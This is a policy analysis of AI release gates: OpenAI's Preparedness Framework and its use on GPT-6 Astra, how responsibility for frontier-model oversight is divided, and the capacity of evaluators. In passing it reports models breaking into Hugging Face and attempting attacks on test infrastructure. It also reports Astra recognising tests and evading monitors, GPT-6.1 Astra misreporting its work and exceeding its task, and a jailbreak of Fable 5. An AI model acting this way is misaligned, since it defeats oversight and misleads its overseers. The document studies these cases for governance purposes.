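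Only six companies have conditions for both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI have them only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere has neither. The difference matters because thieves can steal a dangerous model while it is still in development, and the model itself can cause harm if it escapes its test environment. The count predates Anthropic's current policy, which no longer includes the company's pledge to pause.

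A threshold such as "helps someone make a weapon" needs a baseline, because a model's help has to be compared with the help available elsewhere. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. The Anthropic policy quoted in METR's March edition used the online resources of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline is safer than a moving one. If a company compared each model with the best one already on sale, every new model would look only slightly more helpful, and many small increases could together pass the threshold without anyone stopping them.

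OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its gate in unusual detail. It covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats the result as the least the model can do.
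2. A Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If the score passes a level fixed in advance, this suggests that the model has reached the threshold, but the group judges on all the evidence and can ask for deeper study.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains.
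4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group can't block a release by withholding its advice, since the leadership can decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. The board is therefore the only real check inside the company, and it acts after the decision.

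If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could satisfy this rule by specifying the safeguards without building them, although elsewhere the framework also requires them to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. A larger problem is that the framework lists many security practices for High models and none for Critical ones. OpenAI left this hardest standard for later and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

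If a rival releases a model of similar ability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements, provided that it acknowledges this publicly, finds that overall risk does not meaningfully increase and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had earlier promised not to release anything above "medium" risk, and reported that experts were divided over the April 2025 revision. Alaga and Schuett, by contrast, want a discovery at one company to make others more careful. When a model fails its tests, other developers would learn of it and pause work on similar models too. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that competition law might be an obstacle.

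### GPT-6 Astra as a gate in operation

OpenAI applied this gate to its Astra model in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model was Critical. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments, and the announcement did not identify the people who had decided. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent.

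"Cannot rule out" is a good wording for a trigger because it brings in tighter controls while there is still doubt about the model. Astra came under such controls 25 days before OpenAI confirmed that it was Critical. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have trained and tested Astra for most of August under rules meant for weaker models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. When monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated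 that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

The two-week pause was a response to the July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The capability threshold led to the extra restrictions on Astra, but not to the pause. Without the incident, OpenAI might have applied those restrictions and continued the rest of its training, so the August slowdown is weaker evidence for capability gates than it first appears.

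It is hard to judge whether OpenAI followed its written rule. The framework called for a halt to development until there was a Critical standard, yet some Astra training and evaluation continued. OpenAI could fairly answer that it specified the new controls as soon as it saw the danger, and that the continuing work already met them. But the August announcements describe "stricter" and "strictest" controls without identifying them as the Critical standard. The promised revision of the framework had not come first either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting it on the same day.

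The company restarted its large training run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. The evidence was mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which Astra attacked a widely used browser with almost no human guidance. It broke a version that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and the official release after another 12. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and so kept Astra below the Critical threshold. To its credit, it chose the more cautious classification, even though this brought delay and extra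 cost.

On 1 September, OpenAI also made a judgment that suited it better, concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. This time the decision-makers are known, because the system card records a recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group and then a determination by OpenAI's leadership. Release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Only a small group of testers got Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users may have to review an action that the monitors flag, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface will stop.

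OpenAI had evidence for its safeguards. When it tested attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, and other safeguards back up those refusals. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding infrastructure, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra could often tell when researchers were testing it, and the system card, as amended on 9 September, warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also concedes that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI was therefore relying on monitoring that was getting weaker. "Sufficiently minimize" has no numerical threshold, so an outsider can't work out how much weaker the monitoring would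 have to get before OpenAI reached a different conclusion.

OpenAI's handling of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence that a gate can hold. On 28 September, the company shelved the release planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking. The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, though under the framework the chief executive or his delegate makes it.

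This was a readiness gate, because the reported problem was the model's behaviour rather than a newly crossed capability threshold. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting honestly on its work. OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to keep that bar low, but it enforced the bar this time. However, Jain gave no measurement of the bar, so when the next version passes, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether the model has improved or the bar has changed. The announcement concerned release to users, which is a separate gate from whether OpenAI's own staff may work with the model.

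### Combining dates with conditions

In the early 1990s, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed *assumption-based planning* to help the US Army plan under uncertainty. Planners first list a plan's assumptions and identify those that could fail during its lifetime. For each of these, they choose a *signpost*, an observable sign that the assumption is weakening. They also choose *shaping actions*, which help to keep the assumption true, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. If a plan assumes that there will be enough auditors by 2028, the number of qualified firms is a signpost, paying for training is a shaping action, and lending government testers to the audits is a hedging action.

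*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, which Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues published in 2013, goes further by preparing a sequence of measures. They worked on water management in the Netherlands, where nobody knows how fast the sea will rise but a new barrier takes many years to build. For each measure they estimate a tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets its objective. A dyke might cope with half a metre of sea-level rise, which could come in 2050 or 2100. The planners map which measures can follow which, so that they don't pick a cheap first step that blocks a necessary later one. They then monitor indicators, called signposts, and set a *trigger*, the reading at which work on the next measure must begin. The trigger has to come before the tipping point by at least the time the next measure takes to prepare.

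This last idea carries over well to AI. Suppose the ministry decides that a model is too dangerous for customers once it can complete, unaided, a network intrusion that would take a skilled attacker 40 hours. The institute needs eight months to hire and train the extra testers for such a model. If the length of intrusion that models can complete doubles every four months, it will double twice in that time, so hiring must start when a model can complete a 10-hour intrusion. If the length doubles every three months, hiring must start at about 6 hours. These lower thresholds are also easier to measure than the 40-hour limit because, at least with METR's current tasks, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

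With that trigger, the invented plan could combine all four kinds of gate:

- *Capability:* every three months the institute reports the longest intrusion that any model has completed. At 6 hours, the ministry releases the hiring budget and the company starts to build stronger safeguards.
- *Readiness:* at 40 hours, a model stays in-house until the institute has tried and failed to get past those safeguards.
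- *Event:* if a model breaks into a real network, the ministry acts as though the 40-hour level had been reached, whatever the tests showed.
- *Date:* if the institute misses two reports in a row, the ministry releases the hiring budget anyway.

The date is included here only so that a missing measurement doesn't hold up the whole plan. How to combine a date with a condition depends on what the gate controls. A protective duty should begin when the date arrives or the condition is met, whichever comes first. For example, Illinois could have required audits from 2028, or within six months of a developer's model reaching its highest threshold if that came earlier. A permission should wait until both have happened, so a company that has waited through a 90-day delay still has to show that its safeguards work.

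Adaptive plans also have weaknesses, especially for AI. Dutch planners have long records of sea levels, and measuring the sea does not change how it behaves, whereas Astra may have behaved differently when it was tested. Another weakness is that a party that dislikes what happens at 6 hours will probably argue, at 5 hours, that the test is flawed. It may be right, since tests of AI go out of date quickly. The plan should therefore allow the institute to replace a test, but the old trigger should stay in force until the new test has produced a result.

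## Deciding who is responsible for each task

Each trigger in the invented plan requires a particular body to act. Real plans are often vaguer, with a promise that "stakeholders" will work together. That word covers bodies with very different duties and powers.

### Four roles behind the word "stakeholder"

Besides its *owner*, a task has three other roles. A *party with power to stop* can prevent or reverse a step, no matter who takes it. A *consulted party* may give its view before a decision, but the decision need not follow it. An *affected party* bears the consequences, whether or not it is consulted.

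In the invented plan, the institute is responsible for the tests and consults the trial firms about them, while the ministry can stop the deployment. A hospital that loses its computers in a cyberattack is an affected party, even if it has never heard of the plan. One body can have several roles. The company, for example, is responsible for its safeguards and is also affected by the ministry's decisions.

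If people confuse the roles, a company that the ministry only meant to consult may think it has a veto and treat an unwelcome decision as a breach of the agreement. A testing body that can only recommend may be blamed for a release it could not prevent. Affected parties are the easiest to forget because they have no task, but they need rights, such as notice of a decision, a way to challenge it and a claim to compensation.

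### A table of tasks and bodies

A simple way to find such problems is to make a table with a row for each task and a column for each body. The table below shows the invented plan, with O for owner, S for power to stop, C for consulted and A for affected.

| Task | Company | Institute | Ministry | Trial customers | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | O | O | O | – | A |
| Test the model | – | O | – | C | A |
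| Decide on general release | C | C | O, S | A | A |
| Monitor use after release | – | – | – | A | A |
| Report misuse | O (trial only) | – | – | – | A |
| Punish violations | A | – | – | – | A |

Every row should have one O, but the row for monitoring has none. The institute repeats its tests after major updates, but nobody monitors how people use the model between those tests. The company has to report misuse only during the trial, so the duty ends just as access expands from two hundred firms to everyone. Nobody has the power, at any stage, to punish the company for hiding misuse.

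The first row makes more than one body responsible. All three bodies agreed on the threshold, so if the institute later finds that it is too high, the company can delay a change by withholding its agreement. Making the institute responsible and having it consult the other two would solve this. Shared responsibility does less harm in testing, where two laboratories may find more problems than one would. But each laboratory should have to submit its own report by its own date, or each may wait for the other.

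Reading down the columns also shows where a body is checking its own work, as it is when it owns both the threshold and the test. If a company owns the release decision and nobody else has an S in that row, the public has to rely on the company's word.

### How existing plans fill the table

The United States has several overlapping arrangements. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made CAISI the lead body for evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers. Its voluntary agreements with major developers let it test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also provided access after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that these early agreements did not require public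 reporting or cover every frontier company.

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to "covered frontier models", which have advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, is dated the same day. Anthropic (2026) published a competing framework eight days later.

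The EU and China have binding rules. The EU's AI Act divides the work between the European Commission and the companies that provide models. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, give the leading role to the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator.

| Arrangement | Set the threshold | Test | Decide on release | Monitor | Report | Punish |
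|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Nobody | CAISI, with developers | Company | Nobody | Voluntary sharing of threats | Nobody |
| CAISI agreements | Nobody | CAISI | Company | CAISI may retest | Nobody publicly | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA Director | "The Federal Government" | Company | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| OpenAI blueprint | "Policymakers" | Company, then CAISI | Company | Certified assessors | Company | No named body |
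| Anthropic framework | Legislators, with yearly agency review | Company, then outside evaluator | Company, unless an agency or court blocks it | Company and evaluator | Company | Agency |
| EU AI Act | Legislators and Commission | Company; Commission may also test | Company, unless the Commission restricts the model | Company and Commission | Company | Commission |
| China's 2023 measures | Cyberspace Administration | Company, checked by regulators | Company, once its filing is complete | Company | Company | Regulators |

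The entry for the order's threshold is clearer than the order's text. The order requires the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency to jointly develop a secret benchmark and determine the threshold for a covered model. The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, but doesn't make clear whether he determines the threshold or decides which models reach it. The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks names the NSA first for the benchmark and for a framework on early access, but names the Treasury first for a framework under which companies disclose their models. The order has only one framework, which it assigns to the same three departments. If specialists in reading such documents can't identify a single lead agency, the agencies may also disagree about who leads.

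The EU presumes that a model needs the strictest rules if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The threshold is a crude measure of danger, but a company can predict whether a model will exceed it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) wants developers under the American order to have the same certainty before they finish training. She suggests using a public figure as a first screen while keeping the detailed benchmarks secret.

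The order is vaguer about testing than the Action Plan was eleven months earlier. Under the order, developers give access to "the Federal Government", but it doesn't name a tester. A presidential memorandum issued three days later directed the NSA and three other officials to work with industry on AI security, which the Congressional Research Service notes could include joint testing. CAISI has the agreements and the experience, but its role in the new arrangement depends on what the other agencies leave to it.

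The American arrangements leave the release decision to the company. OpenAI's blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI is able to do the work. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this rule is weakest when the regulator is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Under the executive order, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before it goes to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public gets it.

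Anthropic would let a government agency act against a company if the company had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the outcome, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the company or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to go to court for these remedies, and that the agency should not act on its own assessment of the risk. The agency's power to stop a deployment would then depend largely on an outside evaluator's report. If the evaluator missed a danger that the agency had noticed, the agency might have no ground to act.

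The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself without needing such a report and, if necessary, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It does not approve releases in advance.

In China, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Providers treat this as a condition for public launch. It is the firmest release gate in the table, but the tests mostly concern prohibited content, and the measures don't apply to models used only in-house. A separate document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards body revised in September 2025, covers the dangers that worry Western authors, such as weapons and loss of control over AI. However, it is guidance and assigns tasks only to broad groups such as developers and users. No binding rule connects the regulator's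 power over release to these catastrophic risks.

Punishment is often the task these plans specify least. The executive order tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers but contains no penalty for developers. OpenAI's blueprint calls for "enforceable consequences" without naming an enforcer. Anthropic wants fines that rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. It would also require each company to name the corporate officer mainly accountable for its safety framework, which is the clearest assignment of responsibility in any of the American documents.

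### Who could stop a release in June 2026

Two episodes that month tested the executive order's division of tasks before the agencies had finished the framework. The first began on 12 June, when Anthropic received an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was the public version of the model, and Mythos was a version with some safeguards lifted for a smaller group of users. The directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing the models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive the first known American use of export controls against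 a particular frontier model.

The government feared that the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), which cites a Reuters account of the letter. Anthropic understood that the immediate cause was a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable's safeguards. It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that a report it reviewed showed abilities that other public models also had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders can't judge which side was right because the government published no detailed finding.

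On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the company had agreed to security commitments. Access began to return on 1 July.

The order did not give the Commerce Department power to stop a release. The relevant section mentions the department only as a party to be consulted, through its standards institute. The order also rules out using that section to authorize compulsory licensing. But its final section preserves departments' existing legal powers, and Commerce used one of those. Anyone filling in the table for a real plan therefore also has to look outside the plan for powers to stop a release.

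Commerce also used a power that was poorly suited to the task. Export controls restrict access by foreigners, so they suit concerns about foreign intelligence services but not about jailbreaks, which an American criminal could use just as well. The directive affected American users only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign ones. The American users had no role in the decision, and De Mooy notes that they had no warning and no published criteria for when the models might return.

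In the second episode, which looked gentler, two White House offices asked OpenAI in late June to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had made such a request before a release. One of the offices was the Office of the National Cyber Director, though under the order the Director is only consulted about covered models. Access began with 20 partners, and Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer.

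CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI its approval, and the public release followed two days later. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also presented the limited launch as part of its voluntary engagement with the government, but said it did not prefer to release models this way.

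Formally, OpenAI decided when to release GPT-5.6, but the request came two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models, and a company in that position would think hard before refusing. De Mooy suspects that developers complied because resisting would have hurt them more. Such an arrangement makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If attackers had used GPT-5.6 to do serious damage in August, the White House could have said that the company chose to release it, and the company could have pointed to the government's tests.

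An assessor can record both the formal owner of a task and the body whose wishes decided the outcome. In its statement, Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says this should happen under a law with a fair and transparent process. Under such a law, the formal owner and the body that decides would more often be the same.

### Companies checking themselves

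Companies have good reasons to test their own models. They can test during training, and they employ many of the few people who can do this work. Both company proposals keep these tests and add an outside check.

OpenAI proposes a yearly audit by an independent firm, which the audited company would hire and pay. Khan raises the well-known problem that auditors depend on the companies they audit. Khan also points out that the audit would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it perfectly.

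Under Anthropic's version, the outside evaluator would examine the substance in more depth. It would see the full risk report, test the most capable models and publish any disagreement with the company's view of the risk. The company could not suppress criticism, except to protect confidential information. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, an agency might rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. These protections are sensible, but Anthropic concedes that the supply of evaluators is not yet mature, and its rule would apply within six months of a law's passage.

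Khan questions why the evaluators have to be private firms. The government uses private assessors for cloud services because there are too many services for it to check itself, but she counts only about five frontier developers. Government testers would also have easier access to the classified information that some tests require. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private evaluators may make sense as the number of model versions and internal uses grows.

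Another argument for the mix is that a government tester can be independent of the companies but not of politicians. Days after the executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A private evaluator with a right to publish could at least disagree in public.

Fable shows that outside testing can't settle a release by itself. According to Anthropic's statement, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The US government still forced the model offline within days of release. New evidence can justify that, since no testing is exhaustive, but a body that overrides a recent evaluation should have to explain in writing what the evaluators missed.

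### One agency setting and verifying the standard

According to a fellowship memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the executive order gives the NSA both a role in writing the benchmark and the final decision on which models meet it. Without outside experts to find errors, the NSA could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Companies could not check whether the NSA treated them alike, and they might not take part in a voluntary scheme on those terms.

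Under the memo's proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and Lincoln Laboratory at MIT, would do the testing. The government agencies would still write the benchmark. The centre would test a model in a secure facility, then report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The Director of the NSA would make the final decision with that report on file. The memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards.

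Defenders of the order can reply that secrecy keeps attackers from learning what the tests look for, and that one agency with full information can act faster than several. The memo's plan addresses the secrecy concern because the centres already do classified work, but it would be slower, as the memo acknowledges. A more serious limitation is that the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, sponsors these centres. They would be independent of AI companies but only partly so of the agency whose judgment they were checking. They would probably find a technical mistake but would be less likely to resist a political decision.

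OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI a similar double role, since CAISI would write the evaluation standards, evaluate models and certify the outside assessors. Critics who object to the NSA's position should therefore ask for the same separation at CAISI.

An easier reform is to publish more of the rules. De Mooy points out that American export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The Federation of American Scientists also wants published criteria for "trusted partners", because early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage as well as a security measure. By August, about 100 organizations had this early access, by De Mooy's count, and the government had not published how it chose them. She also reported that the White House intended to keep the whole framework secret.

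The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) views the order more favourably, welcoming it as the beginning of the institutions needed to detect and respond to AI crises. The two positions are compatible, since an agency has to exist before anyone can divide its powers. But dividing them becomes harder once the agency has built its staff and routines around both jobs.

### Federal against state rules

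OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state rules on the same frontier risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The argument for this is reasonable, because a model released in one state is available in all of them, and only the federal government has classified intelligence about how an enemy might use it. Separate state rules can also make several authorities responsible for the same task, so that a company reports one incident to three authorities that define "incident" differently.

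Khan objects to the order of the steps. California's law is already in force, but the federal tests that would replace part of it still need methods, staff and definitions. If Congress removed the state rules first, nobody might be responsible for some of these tasks for years. OpenAI writes that the override should come with the federal framework "in place", but a law can be in place on the day the president signs it, long before the agency can test anything.

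Anthropic would support Congress overriding state law only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the one the company proposes, and only for the functions that the regime covers. States could still regulate everything else, and compliance with federal rules would not protect a company from claims under state law. The disadvantage is that companies would still face some of the legal uncertainty that OpenAI wants to remove.

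The dispute is partly about trust in Washington, which no drafting can settle, but a gate could resolve the part about timing. For example, each state duty could lapse only after the federal body had performed the same task for a year and an independent office had confirmed it. Companies would face two sets of rules for a while, which would be a real burden but a smaller problem than a year with no rules.

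### Rules that suit the firms that write them

The most common criticism of the two company proposals is that large firms favour rules that they can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a growing company must pass to reach the frontier. The cost depends on a threshold that the blueprint doesn't define.

Anthropic's proposal is less open to this criticism. It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups would be covered. But a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would also be exempt, and Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may become necessary.

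Khan argues that the more lasting influence comes from measurement. The blueprint asks CAISI to work with frontier developers on ways to measure how much AI is accelerating its own development, partly using the developers' data. There is no agreed measure yet, so the first one will probably shape what counts as dangerous for years. CAISI needs the companies' help because they have most of the expertise. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final wording under public control.

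A draft of the executive order provided for up to 90 days of early access, while the signed order has 30, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico. That outcome suits large companies, but it doesn't prove that they arranged it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that President Trump had withdrawn an earlier version because he worried that it "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China, so he may have reached the companies' preferred answer for his own reasons.

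A better test is to look for clauses that would place a new burden on the company proposing them. Anthropic already submits its systems to CAISI and UK AISI before deployment, so compulsory testing would change more for any competitor that doesn't. Anthropic proposed fines tied to worldwide revenue and an agency able to ban its next model, both of which would be new burdens. OpenAI's blueprint contains new burdens too, such as compulsory audits and liability for severe harms, but it lets the company decide whether to release a model, which is the decision worth most to OpenAI commercially.

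### What wider participation adds

The disputes described so far are between governments, companies and specialists. In *The Last Vote*, a four-phase plan lasting more than six years, Sahoo and Chhawacharia want civil society to take part as well. Their list of risks covers damage to democratic institutions as well as harm to individuals, and they propose an incident severity score that reflects the perspectives of different groups. Those perspectives could add information that a technical evaluator lacks. For example, an election official might recognise that a flood of plausible false notices about polling places is serious, even if each one looks trivial to a software tester.

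Whoever decides how much weight each group's view gets is effectively setting the threshold. A score that combines many views may hide this choice. It would be clearer to publish each group's assessment separately and have one owner explain the final decision.

There is little evidence on whether consultation changes decisions. In one clear case, it helped a company. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to the state senator who introduced California's Senate Bill 1047, requesting changes. Amendments the next month dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred, both of which Anthropic had asked for. In May 2025, OpenAI abandoned a plan to free its business from the control of its non-profit parent. It had heard from civic leaders, but also from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged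 the plan in court.

The consulted parties had leverage in both cases. Anthropic's support was useful to a bill that most of the industry opposed, and the attorneys general had legal powers. Neither case concerned a model release, and it is hard to know how much the civic leaders would have achieved alone.

Advice without such power is easier to ignore. In 2021, a US agency set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to coordinate cyber defence with companies. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency's advisory committee recommended clearer membership requirements, but the collaborative never published a clear set of criteria.

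Consulting people also takes time, and an urgent decision can't wait for a public hearing. Participation is therefore most useful for thresholds, access criteria and definitions of harm, which a plan can settle months before a model arrives. In the invented plan, the institute could ask hospitals how long they can work without their computers before patients are in danger. If the answer is four hours, a three-day deadline for the company to report misuse is too long, and the ministry should have to shorten it or publish its reason for keeping it.

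## Checking whether the responsible bodies can do the work

Assigning a task to a body doesn't ensure that the body can do it. If the ministry shortens the company's reporting deadline from three days to four hours, hospitals gain nothing unless the institute has someone on duty at night to read the reports. An assessor needs separate evidence for each part of a body's capacity, because plenty of one part rarely makes up for a lack of another.

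### What counts as evidence

- *Staff:* the number of filled posts, and the skills of the people in them. A hiring plan or a job advertisement shows only that a body wants staff.
- *Money:* a budget line that the body can spend this year. In the United States, Congress first authorizes spending and then appropriates it, and only an appropriation pays salaries.
- *Technical access:* a signed agreement or a legal right that specifies which version of a model the testers get, at what point and for how long.
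- *Legal power:* a statute that lets the body demand information, delay a release or impose a fine. A later official can usually withdraw a memorandum without asking the legislature.
- *Time:* the number of days between access and release, compared with the number that a proper test takes.

A detailed evaluation report is strong evidence that the testers had staff, money, access and time at least once. It doesn't show that they could do the same for five models in a row, or that anyone had to act on what they found.

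### CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office

The table compares three public bodies that plans for frontier AI often rely on. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Part of capacity | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's | Over 125 in 2025, for all its duties |
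| Money | About $15 million in 2026 | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Technical access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal right to request it |
| Legal power | None over companies | None over companies | Fines, restriction or withdrawal of a model |
| Time before release | Up to 30 days under the June order | Depends on the developer | No fixed period, but can test after release |

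CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. That total is less than a fifth of what the Institute for Progress considers the minimum, and CAISI will lose a third of it when the loan runs out.

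Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times. The loan probably explains the difference, since eight times $10 million and slightly under six times $15 million are both between $80 million and $90 million.

CAISI's technical staff are well regarded and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. But the center has struggled to keep a director. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also became CAISI's acting director, and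 the center still had no permanent director in early November.

The formal arrangements for access look better. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply model versions with reduced or no safeguards. But a developer can decline to supply such a version.

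As of July, Congress had not given CAISI a permanent statutory basis. In February, four senators introduced a bill to do so, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a similar bill on 25 June. The House version would authorize $20 million a year, the most that House rules allowed. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

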